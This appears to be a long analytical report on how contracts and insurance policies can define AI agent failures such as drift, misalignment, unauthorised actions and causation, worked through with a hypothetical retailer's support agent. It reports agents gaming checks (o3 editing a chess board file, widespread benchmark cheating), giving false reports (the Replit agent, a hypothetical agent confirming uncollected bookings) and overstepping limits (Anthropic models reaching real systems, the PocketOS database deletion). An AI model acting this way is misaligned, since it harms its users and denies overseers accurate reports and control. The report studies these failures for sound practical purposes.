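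Testing on both new and old questions costs more but gives some evidence of why accuracy has fallen. If accuracy falls to 92% on new questions but stays at 95% on the old ones, marked with an updated key, the mix of questions has probably changed. If both fall, the more likely causes are a new model, the retailer's own changes, or the agent still giving answers that are out of date.

The provider may also replace the model on which the baseline was measured. Suppose it retires the model in June and moves the retailer to a successor that scores 93% on the old questions. The retailer will call this a decline of two points, while the provider may say that a new product needs its own baseline. Munich Re suggests that an insurer could respond to a decline in the underlying model by pausing the policy, changing the threshold or changing the price. This is reasonable for an insurer that priced a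 different model, but a pause would remove the retailer's cover when it was most likely to need it.

The parties could avoid the argument by applying the guarantee's 95% threshold to the agent "whichever model it uses". The provider could also agree to run the old questions on any successor model before switching to it. An insurer would probably still want to change its price from the date of the switch, which seems fair as long as the old terms apply to earlier answers.

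Harder questions cause a different dispute. Suppose the agent answers 98% of simple questions correctly and 83% of complicated ones. When 20% of questions are complicated, its overall accuracy is 95%. After the wardrobes go on sale, 40% are complicated and overall accuracy falls to 92%, although the agent's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

The provider can show that accuracy is still 95% if the test results are weighted by the old mix of questions, while the retailer can show that 300 more customers a month are getting a wrong answer. Both calculations are correct, so the contract has to specify which one applies. For the provider's guarantee, the old mix seems fairer, since the retailer decided to sell wardrobes. The retailer would want an insurance policy to count the answers customers actually received. Armilla appears willing to cover some losses of this kind. Its product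 page describes the liability policy responding to a claim after a shift in input data leads a loan model to misclassify applicants.

### Why drift is easier to define, and what it leaves out

Drift is easier to write into a contract than hallucination because the parties can compare the agent with its own earlier performance. They still need to decide which answers are wrong, but a rough definition does less harm if they apply it the same way each time. The automated grader in the hallucination section put the agent's error rate at more than twice its true value, but it would measure a three-point decline in performance as 2.6 points. The parties don't need to agree on why the agent got worse unless the contract treats some causes differently.

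The main weakness of defining failure as a decline from earlier performance is that it would not cover the errors of an agent that is right only 85% of the time from its first day and stays at that level. A guarantee with a fixed threshold of 95% would cover them, but an insurer is unlikely to offer that threshold for an agent that has never reached it.

Slow declines can also go uncovered. *CaDrift* describes incremental drift, in which the data change slightly at every step. Suppose a policy pays only for a fall of more than two points within the policy year, and the insurer sets a new baseline at each annual renewal. If an agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 93.5%, then to 92% and then to 90.5% over three years, the policy never pays, even though the agent now gives 450 more wrong answers a month than at the start.

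Average accuracy can also improve while losses grow. Suppose a wrong shop address costs the retailer $5 and a wrong refund costs $180. At 95% accuracy, the agent makes 500 errors a month, 450 in addresses and 50 in refunds, which cost $11,250 in total. A new version is right 96% of the time, but its 400 errors are split evenly between addresses and refunds and cost $37,000. This would not be a failure under any definition based on falling accuracy. The parties could measure the cost of errors instead, but they would have to agree in advance what each kind of error costs.

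## Misalignment

A rising score can be a sign of failure. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to keep the average customer satisfaction rating above 4.5 out of 5. The next month, 800 customers ask for refunds and 300 of them qualify. The agent approves 700 requests, including 400 that it should have refused. The rating climbs from 4.2 to 4.7, but the 400 improper refunds average $120 each, so the retailer loses $48,000. Every refund is below the $200 limit, and the agent may not have told the customers anything false.

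Many AI researchers generally use "misalignment" to describe a system that can do what people want but pursues something else. Several kinds of failure fit that description, and from the outside they can look the same as a simple mistake.

### Gaming, wrong goals, deception and incompetence

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

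In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended, and the difference appears only when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, because it had learned to reach the end of the level.

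Deception means giving people a false picture of what the system is doing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Incompetence is different from all of these. If the retailer's agent reads the delivery date 3/4 as 3 April instead of 4 March, it may refund a lamp after the 30 days have run out. Most researchers would not call that misalignment, because the agent applied the right rule to the wrong date.

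Any of the four could explain the $48,000 loss. The agent may have issued refunds to raise its ratings, or learned in training to please whoever is complaining. It may have recorded customers as eligible when it had evidence that they were not, or it may have misread the returns page. The payment log would show the same 400 refunds in each case.

Real incidents are similarly hard to sort. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier labelled by type. It labelled only 6.0% "reward hacking" and 43.1% "other misalignment", the second most common label. A report can have several labels, and nobody has verified the reports, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each failure is. Still, an insurer would find it hard to price a peril when so many reports fall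 into a catch-all category.

### How insurers use the word

The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in the London market outside Lloyd's, uses the term differently. Its example of agent misalignment, in a March 2026 note, is an agent that misreads what a consumer intended. Suppose a customer writes, "I need another of these lamps, mine came broken," and the agent charges her $180 for a second lamp instead of sending a free replacement. An underwriter who follows the note would call this misalignment. A researcher would more likely call it a comprehension failure, since nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing any goal other than serving her.

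The difference would matter greatly in an exclusion. If "misalignment" includes misread requests, excluding it removes cover for a support agent's everyday misunderstandings. If the term has its research sense, the exclusion would leave those misunderstandings covered but remove cover for losses such as the 400 refunds, provided the insurer could prove why the agent approved them.

No publicly available policy, warranty or SLA appears to define misalignment. According to Leung and colleagues, some insurers emphasise drift when presenting their AI products in public, while others emphasise hallucination, intellectual property, autonomous systems or deepfakes. A buyer may still be covered for misalignment under a broader term such as "AI Agent Failure", which Leung and colleagues treat as including any threat it plausibly describes. Model providers do not promise aligned behaviour in their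 standard terms either, and all 400 mistaken refunds would count as successful requests under an uptime SLA.

The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* notes that insurers did not draft current policy wordings with fully autonomous systems in mind, and that it is far from clear whether an agent's autonomous activity counts as a covered event. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to write cover for AI with "durable definitions". Their use of "alignment" is closer to the research usage, since they treat it as something that tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can track. They place loss of control over AI in a separate group of catastrophes that would need purpose-built institutions, such as a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models.

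### Whose intention the agent should follow

Every definition of misalignment compares behaviour with somebody's intention. For a support agent, the intention could be the customer's, the retailer's, the model provider's or the public's, and these intentions often conflict.

Two more cases can be compared with the generous refunds. In the first, the retailer tells the agent never to mention that the law entitles customers to a free repair of faulty furniture after the 30-day return period. The agent obeys, and 200 customers each pay $90 for repairs that should have been free. In the second, a customer asks the agent to have a wardrobe collected. The agent tells her it has booked a courier, but it never used the booking tool, and she waits at home all day.

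| Behaviour | Customer's intention | Retailer's intention | Model provider's intention | Public's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds too generously to raise ratings | Consistent | Contrary to its purpose, but consistent with its written target | Probably contrary: it wants the model to serve a business's real aims | Little at stake |
| Hides a legal right on the retailer's orders | Contrary | Consistent | Contrary, if its rules forbid harmful deception of users | Contrary, judging by consumer law |
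| Reports a collection it never booked | Contrary | Contrary | Contrary | Contrary |

The false report is the easy case. The hidden legal right shows why a contract cannot just refer to "the user's intention" or "the intended behaviour". If the standard is the retailer's intention, the agent behaved perfectly. If it is the customers', the retailer could claim on its insurance for $18,000 of harm that it ordered. Insurers would refuse to cover that, because they generally require a loss to be accidental. (Whether the agent itself can intend anything in law is a separate matter.)

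Even the retailer's intention may be uncertain. The marketing manager who set the rating target may be delighted with a 4.7 rating, while the finance manager wants the $48,000 back. The provider would argue that its model pursued the target it was given. The retailer would reply that no sensible employee would have read the target as permission to ignore the returns page. That reply is convincing, but it relies on an unwritten purpose, which each side can describe in its own favor.

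For a contract between these two parties, the most practical standard is the retailer's dated written instructions, with an order of priority. If the instructions had ranked the law first, the returns page second and the rating target third, the 400 refunds would have broken a written instruction. An arbitrator could then decide the case without asking what goal the agent was pursuing. An instruction to hide a legal right would have no effect under the same ranking, but the retailer is unlikely to propose a clause that makes its own misconduct a breach.

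### How a developer told misconfiguration, mistake and misalignment apart

It is harder to establish why an agent acted as it did, as Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to TechSpot, the company attributed the incidents to a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

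At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. In September it revised this view after finding two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also identified a fourth incident, which it has not yet studied in the same depth.

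Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they continued. A model might have continued because it sincerely but wrongly believed that its target was part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to this. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators reran the model with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic still judged the model reckless because it had hardly questioned its assumption.

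The investigators were more worried about Claude Mythos 5. When they showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. But during the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

They then restarted the model partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. When it was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger signs that the situation was real made it write that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. But it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time in either case. If the model had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated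 way to carry out the same plan.

This is good evidence of something worse than a mistake, but it would be open to serious challenge in court. Anthropic used AI graders whose judgements it could not fully check, and it called its ratings of the individual incidents subjective. The models' answers to follow-up questions changed with the phrasing, and attempts to read their internal states gave only weak indications. Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an evaluation organisation.

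It also never found the models pursuing a goal of their own. They stuck to the exercises they had been given, and the problem was the means they were willing to use. A contract that defined misalignment as "pursuing an unintended goal" might therefore exclude the incidents that Anthropic itself calls misaligned.

Such investigations cost far more than most contract disputes are worth. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of API access to models, which OpenAI supplied free. They also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. The retailer has no right to a provider's internal records under ordinary terms, and the provider may have retired the model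 before a hearing.

A cheaper version may be enough for the 400 refunds. The retailer could give a copy of its agent the month's 800 requests and ask only whether each customer qualifies for a refund. If the copy rejects nearly all of the 400 customers whom the agent wrongly refunded, the agent probably did not misread the returns page. The retailer could then rerun the requests in a test system without the rating target. If wrongful refunds fall from 400 to 40, the target is the likely cause. At 50 cents an answer, the two runs would together cost about $800. But the result would be persuasive only if the provider still offered the same version of the model.

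The label for an incident can change without any change in the facts. Under a policy that covered misalignment and excluded misconfiguration, a claim based on Anthropic's incidents would have looked weak in August and much stronger in September. Contracts can avoid this problem by using a trigger that does not depend on why the agent acted as it did.

### Actions outside the operating envelope

One substitute is a contract that pays when an agent does something it was not permitted to do. Leung and colleagues define an agent's permitted operating envelope as the behaviour that the organisation "intended and technically enabled". The envelope includes the agent's instructions, the data and tools it can reach, its transaction limits, and the points where it must ask a person for approval.

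The retailer can set its $200 refund limit by writing "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions or by programming the payment system to reject any larger refund from the agent's account. Leung and colleagues do not count the written instruction alone as a control boundary, because the agent can still make the payment. In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database despite an instruction not to touch it.

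Experiments support their scepticism about written limits. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. Explicitly banning a list of methods, with a threat of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Anthropic found that the position of an instruction also matters. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

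The losses that the trigger covers also depend on whether the limit is only written or is enforced by the payment system. If it is only written, the agent might refund $350, and the payment log would be proof of the breach. A payment system that enforces the limit would reject that refund, so there would be no loss. Insurers will prefer customers with enforced limits, but for those customers the trigger applies only when the control itself fails. Their remaining losses come from actions that the system allows, such as 400 refunds averaging $120.

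An agent can also evade an enforced limit on individual payments by splitting a larger payment. Asked to refund a $500 sofa, it could make two payments of $200 and one of $100, and the payment system would accept all three. A limit on the total refunded per order would prevent this.

Leung and colleagues' definition has a gap between "intended" and "technically enabled". The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was enabled but not intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by AISI, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The parties therefore need to write down what an agent may do with each tool, as well as which tools it can reach. The instructions in Anthropic's tests did not set such limits, as none of them specified which systems were in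 scope.

The retailer and its provider might use this wording:

> An Unauthorised Action is any use of a tool, account or record by the agent that Annex B did not permit on the date of the action. It includes a series of actions that together exceed a limit in Annex B. An action can be an Unauthorised Action even if the retailer's systems allowed it.

The split refund is an Unauthorised Action if Annex B limits refunds to $200 per order. If Annex B also permits refunds only to customers who qualify under the current returns page, the clause covers all 400 generous refunds. It also covers the refund based on the misread date, because it applies whether the agent was misaligned or incompetent. This helps the retailer, which has lost the money either way. The provider will charge more for accepting both, and will probably want an exception for instructions, such as the rating target, that pushed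 the agent towards the breach.

The clause does not cover the wardrobe that nobody collected, because the agent used no tool and so did nothing that Annex B prohibited. The clause would not cover the hidden legal right either, unless the retailer had listed its own instruction as forbidden.

### Breach of a published behaviour document

Model providers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in 2026. The retailer could ask its provider to promise that the model will follow the relevant document.

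Such a promise would cover some behaviour that an operating envelope does not. For example, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution allows a business to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against their basic interests. An agent that hid a customer's right to a free repair would arguably be in breach, even if the retailer had told it to do so. The retailer would be poorly placed to complain, but a regulator or a customer's lawyer might use the constitution as evidence of what the provider considered proper.

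However, the documents have serious weaknesses as contract standards. The provider writes them and can amend them at any time. The retailer could attach a dated copy to its contract, but the provider may train its next model on a newer version, and the two sides would then judge that model by a text it was never meant to follow. Microsoft's code is also still a draft.

The documents also describe aims. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 versions of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. A customer could still argue that the Model Spec is part of the "Documentation" to which OpenAI's services must conform. OpenAI would likely answer that the Model Spec describes how it hopes models will behave, not how they do behave, as a manual would. An arbitrator would probably agree with OpenAI unless the contract expressly named the Model Spec.

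The largest difficulty is that Anthropic's constitution mostly asks Claude to weigh competing considerations and sets only a few absolute prohibitions. A breach of those prohibitions, which cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, would be relatively easy to recognise, but a furniture retailer is very unlikely to need to prove one. In a dispute over the 400 refunds, each side could cite the constitution. The retailer would argue that a helpful agent looks for the purpose behind an instruction, and the provider would reply that the agent gave proper weight to a business customer's explicit target.

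The parties would do better to copy the few sentences they care about into the contract and make each one precise, after which they no longer need the rest of the document. For example, "The agent is honest with customers" could become "The agent will not tell a customer that it has taken an action unless the log records that action".

### A measured rate of one behaviour

The parties could also choose one kind of misbehaviour and limit how often it may occur. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public set of safety tests in December 2026 called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free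 up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A retailer should consider a difference that large when choosing a model, but the cheating rate is much less useful as a trigger for payment.

Smaller differences are hard to prove. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a contract promised a rate below 5%, neither party could show from this result whether the model met it. The average can also hide a problem in a single scenario. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and that one scenario might be the retailer's main use.

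Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data, which makes the scores harder to manipulate. But a provider that lost money over a score would demand to see the items, and disclosing them could spoil the test for everyone else. The contract could instead let an independent expert inspect them in confidence. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and a losing party would no doubt bring that up.

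A score applies to one version of a model and one kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan test, which used attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the original GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model with the 0.8% rate, took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models when its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. A low rate of cheating on office tasks would not have predicted this.

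An agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If the retailer later adds a second agent for complaints and lets the two share notes, a rate measured on a single agent may no longer be accurate for either.

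Studies also count cheating differently. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of the passes in his baseline test involved cheating, while an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. A clause that mentioned only "a cheating rate" could therefore mean either a share of passes or a share of all logs.

The retailer could avoid most of these problems with a narrower measure based on its own records. Suppose the agent tells 400 customers in a month that it has booked a collection, but the log shows a successful booking for only 388 of them. The other 12 reports are false, a rate of 3%. If the provider has promised a rate of no more than 1% and agreed to pay $50 for each false report above that, it owes $400 for the eight extra ones. The parties check every case, so there is no sampling error to dispute. The log also separates the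 agent's failures from other people's, because the agent's report is true if the booking succeeded, even if the courier never came.

Planted tests can extend this to rarer situations. Efroni builds tasks that offer a chance to cheat in a way software can detect, without a person or another model to judge it. The retailer could similarly send the agent 200 test requests a month in a test system with the booking tool switched off. Any reply confirming a collection would then be false, and a simple program could find it if the agent had to record each confirmation in a fixed format.

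A provider that pays for false confirmations can reduce them by making the agent vaguer. An agent that always writes "I have passed on your request" will never falsely confirm a booking, but the customer won't know whether to stay at home. The parties could require a clear yes or no within an hour. They would need another clause for the 400 generous refunds, since the agent reported all of them accurately.

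## What caused the loss, and how many losses there were

Proving that an AI system failed does not settle who pays, because most losses have several causes. Suppose the retailer's warehouse manager asks an AI writing tool for instructions on putting up display shelves. The instructions give too high a pressure for the nail gun. The manager approves them without opening the gun's manual, and a worker uses that pressure after removing the safety guard. A nail goes through a partition and injures a customer, who claims $300,000.

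The retailer's general liability policy would normally pay, but it excludes generative AI, and the writing tool meets any of the usual definitions. The insurer blames the tool, while the retailer blames the manager and the worker, whose ordinary carelessness the policy covers. All three contributed, so whether the policy pays depends largely on the few words in the exclusion that connect AI with the injury.

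### How close the connection must be

"Solely caused by" requires the closest connection. The phrase favours the policyholder in an exclusion, because any second cause keeps the loss covered, but favours the insurer in a promise to pay. In the English case *Jason v Batten* (1969), a man who had a heart attack after a car crash claimed under an accident policy that required the injury to be the only cause of his disablement. He lost because disease had already narrowed his artery.

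"Caused by" usually means "proximately caused by". The proximate cause is the most effective cause, which may not be the last one. New York's highest court applied this test in *Burlington Insurance v. NYC Transit Authority* (2017). A contractor's digging machine touched a live cable that the transit authority had failed to mark, and a transit worker fell from a platform while avoiding the explosion. The contractor's policy also covered the authority, but only for injury "caused, in whole or in part" by the contractor. The court held that the contractor's conduct was not a proximate cause, because the contractor had done nothing wrong, even though its machine had set off the explosion.

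"Arising out of" requires a weaker causal link than proximate cause. In *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the cost of shootings, and its insurance policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The Florida Supreme Court held that the exclusion applied because the phrase requires only some causal connection, more than a coincidence. Texas courts interpret the phrase by asking whether the loss would have happened without the excluded cause.

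The phrase "arising out of" is broad, but it has limits. In *UK Insurance v R&S Pilling* (2019), a mechanic welding his own car set fire to his employer's building. His motor policy covered damage arising out of the car's use, but the UK Supreme Court held that the damage came from the repair.

### When an excluded cause combines with a covered one

Courts also disagree about whether a policy covers a loss when a covered cause and an excluded one both played an important part in it. In California's *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily. While he was driving off-road on a hunting trip, he hit a bump, and the pistol fired and hit his passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the policy still covered the injury, because filing the trigger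 was a careless act that had nothing to do with driving.

English law generally does the opposite. Under *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1973), an exclusion prevails if the excluded cause is about as effective as the covered one. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *University of Exeter v Allianz* (2023), where builders found a bomb from 1942 and disposal experts had to detonate it, which damaged the university's buildings. The policy excluded damage "occasioned by war". The court held that the dropping of the bomb was a proximate cause, so the insurer did not have to pay. In *Derksen v. 539938 Ontario* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada declined to presume that the exclusion prevails, and it expects insurers to use clear words if they want that result.

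Insurers use anti-concurrent causation clauses to exclude a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it at all, whether at the same time as other causes or in any sequence with them. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal appeals court applying Mississippi law enforced one in *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), where the policy covered wind but excluded flood. Two years later, the Mississippi Supreme Court held in *Corban v. USAA* that a similar clause did not remove cover for wind damage that happened before the water arrived. Washington's Supreme Court had gone further in *Safeco v. Hirschmann* (1989), refusing to let an insurer use such wording to avoid covering a loss that a covered cause had set in motion.

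The table applies five versions of the AI exclusion to the nail gun injury.

| The policy excludes injury... | Does the exclusion remove cover for the $300,000 claim? |
|---|---|
| "solely caused by" AI | No: the manager and the worker also caused it |
| "caused by" AI | Probably not, if the court finds the approval or the missing guard more effective. In England, yes if the AI text was about equally effective |
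| "arising out of" AI | Probably, if the correct pressure would have prevented the injury. A California court might still find cover |
| to which AI contributes "in any sequence" | Yes, where courts enforce the clause |
| "in any way involving" AI | Yes on a literal reading, perhaps even if the worker had ignored the text |

In California, the retailer should rely on the removal of the guard, which was careless whatever the instructions said. The manager's mistake is hard to call independent of AI, because the mistake was approving the AI text. In Washington, the order of events favours the insurer, because the AI text came first. The retailer would have to argue that the chain began with an earlier human mistake, such as the decision to have AI write safety instructions.

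The retailer could also dispute the facts. If the worker had used the gun at full pressure for years, correct instructions would have changed nothing, and the loss should fail even the "arising out of" test. The insurer would need evidence that the worker read and followed the text.

### The phrases in AI exclusions

Insurers have mostly chosen wide phrases for AI. The ISO form for general liability uses "arising out of", and Berkley's exclusion uses "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to". Policyholder Pulse found "in any way involving" in wording from Hamilton. Two examples from advisers to policyholders show how far this could reach:

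- Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The builder's own staff reviewed and approved the drawing, but the insurer could still argue that the exclusion applies.
- Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, imagines an email program that suggests a reply with a crucial typo. The fault would normally lie with the person who failed to proofread it.

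Both are warnings about what an insurer might argue, and a court might reject either argument. Insurance Journal reports that the first lawsuits over AI exclusions may concern errors and omissions or directors' and officers' policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* advises policyholders to negotiate to remove the words "arising out of" from the exclusion, or to add an exception for incidental use of AI.

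The retailer could ask for a more specific exception: "Content that an employee has reviewed and approved is the employee's work." This would restore cover for the nail gun claim. The insurer would object, with some reason, that approval is often a formality. Leung and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic found that people approved most of its coding agent's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests became more frequent. To address this, the exception could require a record of what the employee checked, such as the page of the tool's manual that gives the pressure.

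### The PocketOS deletion

A database deletion in 2026 had more causes and involved four companies. The database belonged to PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, and Railway hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), the incident happened on 24 April. The agent was a coding tool made by Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

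*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the events. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found a token, a string of characters that works like a password. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any command. The agent used it to delete the live database with one command, which took nine seconds.

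Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours later, when the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Some later accounts omit this, including an August opinion article, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), which still describes the backups as lost. The recovery makes a large difference to a claim, because PocketOS and its customers lost several days of normal business and a great deal of staff time, but apparently not three months of records.

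Each link in the chain suggests a different party to blame and a different policy.

| Link | What went wrong | Whom it blames | Policy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked, but nothing enforced them | Cursor, or PocketOS for relying on written rules | Cursor's technology errors and omissions policy |
| Broad credential | A token for web addresses could delete a database, and it was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS for storing it, Railway for issuing it | PocketOS's cyber policy, or Railway's errors and omissions policy |
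| No confirmation step | Railway's interface for programs deleted the volume at once | Railway | Railway's errors and omissions policy |
| Model action | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Anthropic or Cursor | An AI policy, if PocketOS had one |
| Backup design | The same command removed access to the backups | Railway, or PocketOS for keeping no recent copy elsewhere | PocketOS's cover for data restoration and lost business |

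If the rental firms sued PocketOS, its own errors and omissions policy might respond as well, whichever link was to blame.

Changing any one of the five links would probably have prevented the deletion or made recovery quick, so all five pass the test of "arising out of". An insurer whose AI exclusion uses that wording need only point to the agent to rely on it. PocketOS would rather describe the event as a hosting failure, and Crane largely did. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he blamed Railway's setup more than the agent, although he admitted that keeping a production key on a company computer was PocketOS's mistake.

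The companies also disagree about the credential. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, lists narrower kinds of token, the narrowest limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Depending on which account is right, PocketOS either chose badly from confusing options or had no narrower token to choose.

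Abdelwahab adds that deletions made through Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay, and that the company has since extended the delay to deletion commands from programs. In an American federal court, PocketOS could not use this later change to prove negligence, because the rules of evidence are meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

An ordinary cyber policy might not cover the loss. Infosecurity Magazine points out that such policies are written with an intruder in mind, while this agent was working for the company and used a valid token. PocketOS could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token for that purpose. Even if that argument succeeded, the claim could fail if PocketOS had not kept isolated backups, which Leung and colleagues say cyber and restoration cover commonly requires. An insurer that did pay could usually take over PocketOS's claims against the other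 companies, but liability limits in their contracts might leave it little to recover.

### Replit, and what an agent reports about itself

A similar deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building a program with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent reportedly deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, created about 4,000 fictitious user records, and wrongly stated that the deleted data was unrecoverable.

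If Lemkin had believed that false report and rebuilt the database by hand, the cost of the unnecessary work would have resulted from both the report and the deletion. A policy that covered false output but excluded unauthorised actions might then have paid for the rebuilding but not for the lost records.

The PocketOS agent, by contrast, wrote what Crane called a confession. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. An arbitrator should be cautious about such a statement, because a model writes it after the event in response to a question. The Replit agent's account of its own work was wrong on an important point. The token, the command and the time of the deletion are better evidence.

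In both cases, an agent with too much access ignored a written rule, but the causes have been labelled differently. Trout and colleagues use Replit as their example of an alignment failure, while the AI Incident Database's automatic classifier put PocketOS under "lack of capability or robustness". A policy that covered only misalignment might therefore appear to cover the Replit deletion but not the PocketOS one.

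### Failures of the underlying model

Insurers worry most about a fault that reaches many customers at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an Aon executive thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. They compare this with exclusions for business that a customer loses when its supplier fails.

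Such an exclusion would remove much of what the retailer wants to insure. It would also require someone to separate the model's errors from the retailer's, which Trout and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible without proper logs. An investigator would need to examine the instructions, the documents the agent retrieved and any data used to adapt the model. Trout and colleagues suggest the investigator could also rerun the question on the model without the software the deployer built around it.

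For the retailer, that last test would be misleading. A bare model has never seen the returns page, so it would have to guess the return period and would usually be wrong. The investigator should instead change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent starts telling customers that they have 60 days to return a lamp. An old returns page is still among its documents, and the provider changed the model a week ago. The investigator asks the question 100 times in each of four setups:

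| | Old page present | Old page removed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 2 wrong answers | 1 wrong answer |
| New model | 30 wrong answers | 1 wrong answer |

At 50 cents an answer, the experiment costs $200. It shows that the old page did almost no harm before the model was updated, and that the new model works well without the page. The provider can truthfully blame the retailer's page, and the retailer can truthfully blame the update. More evidence would not settle the dispute, because the errors come from using the old page with the new model.

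The exclusion therefore needs a rule for combined causes. It might apply "only if the model makes the same error when given correct and current documents". The new model is wrong once in 100 attempts with such documents, so the exclusion does not apply to the errors it makes only with incorrect or old ones. An insurer that fears a bad update would object, because the same update may have exposed old documents at hundreds of other businesses. It could charge for that risk or limit its total payments for any one model version.

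Without logs, nobody could run the experiment. Since an American insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, a retailer with no records might have a stronger claim than one that kept full records. Insurers will presumably respond by requiring good records as a condition of cover.

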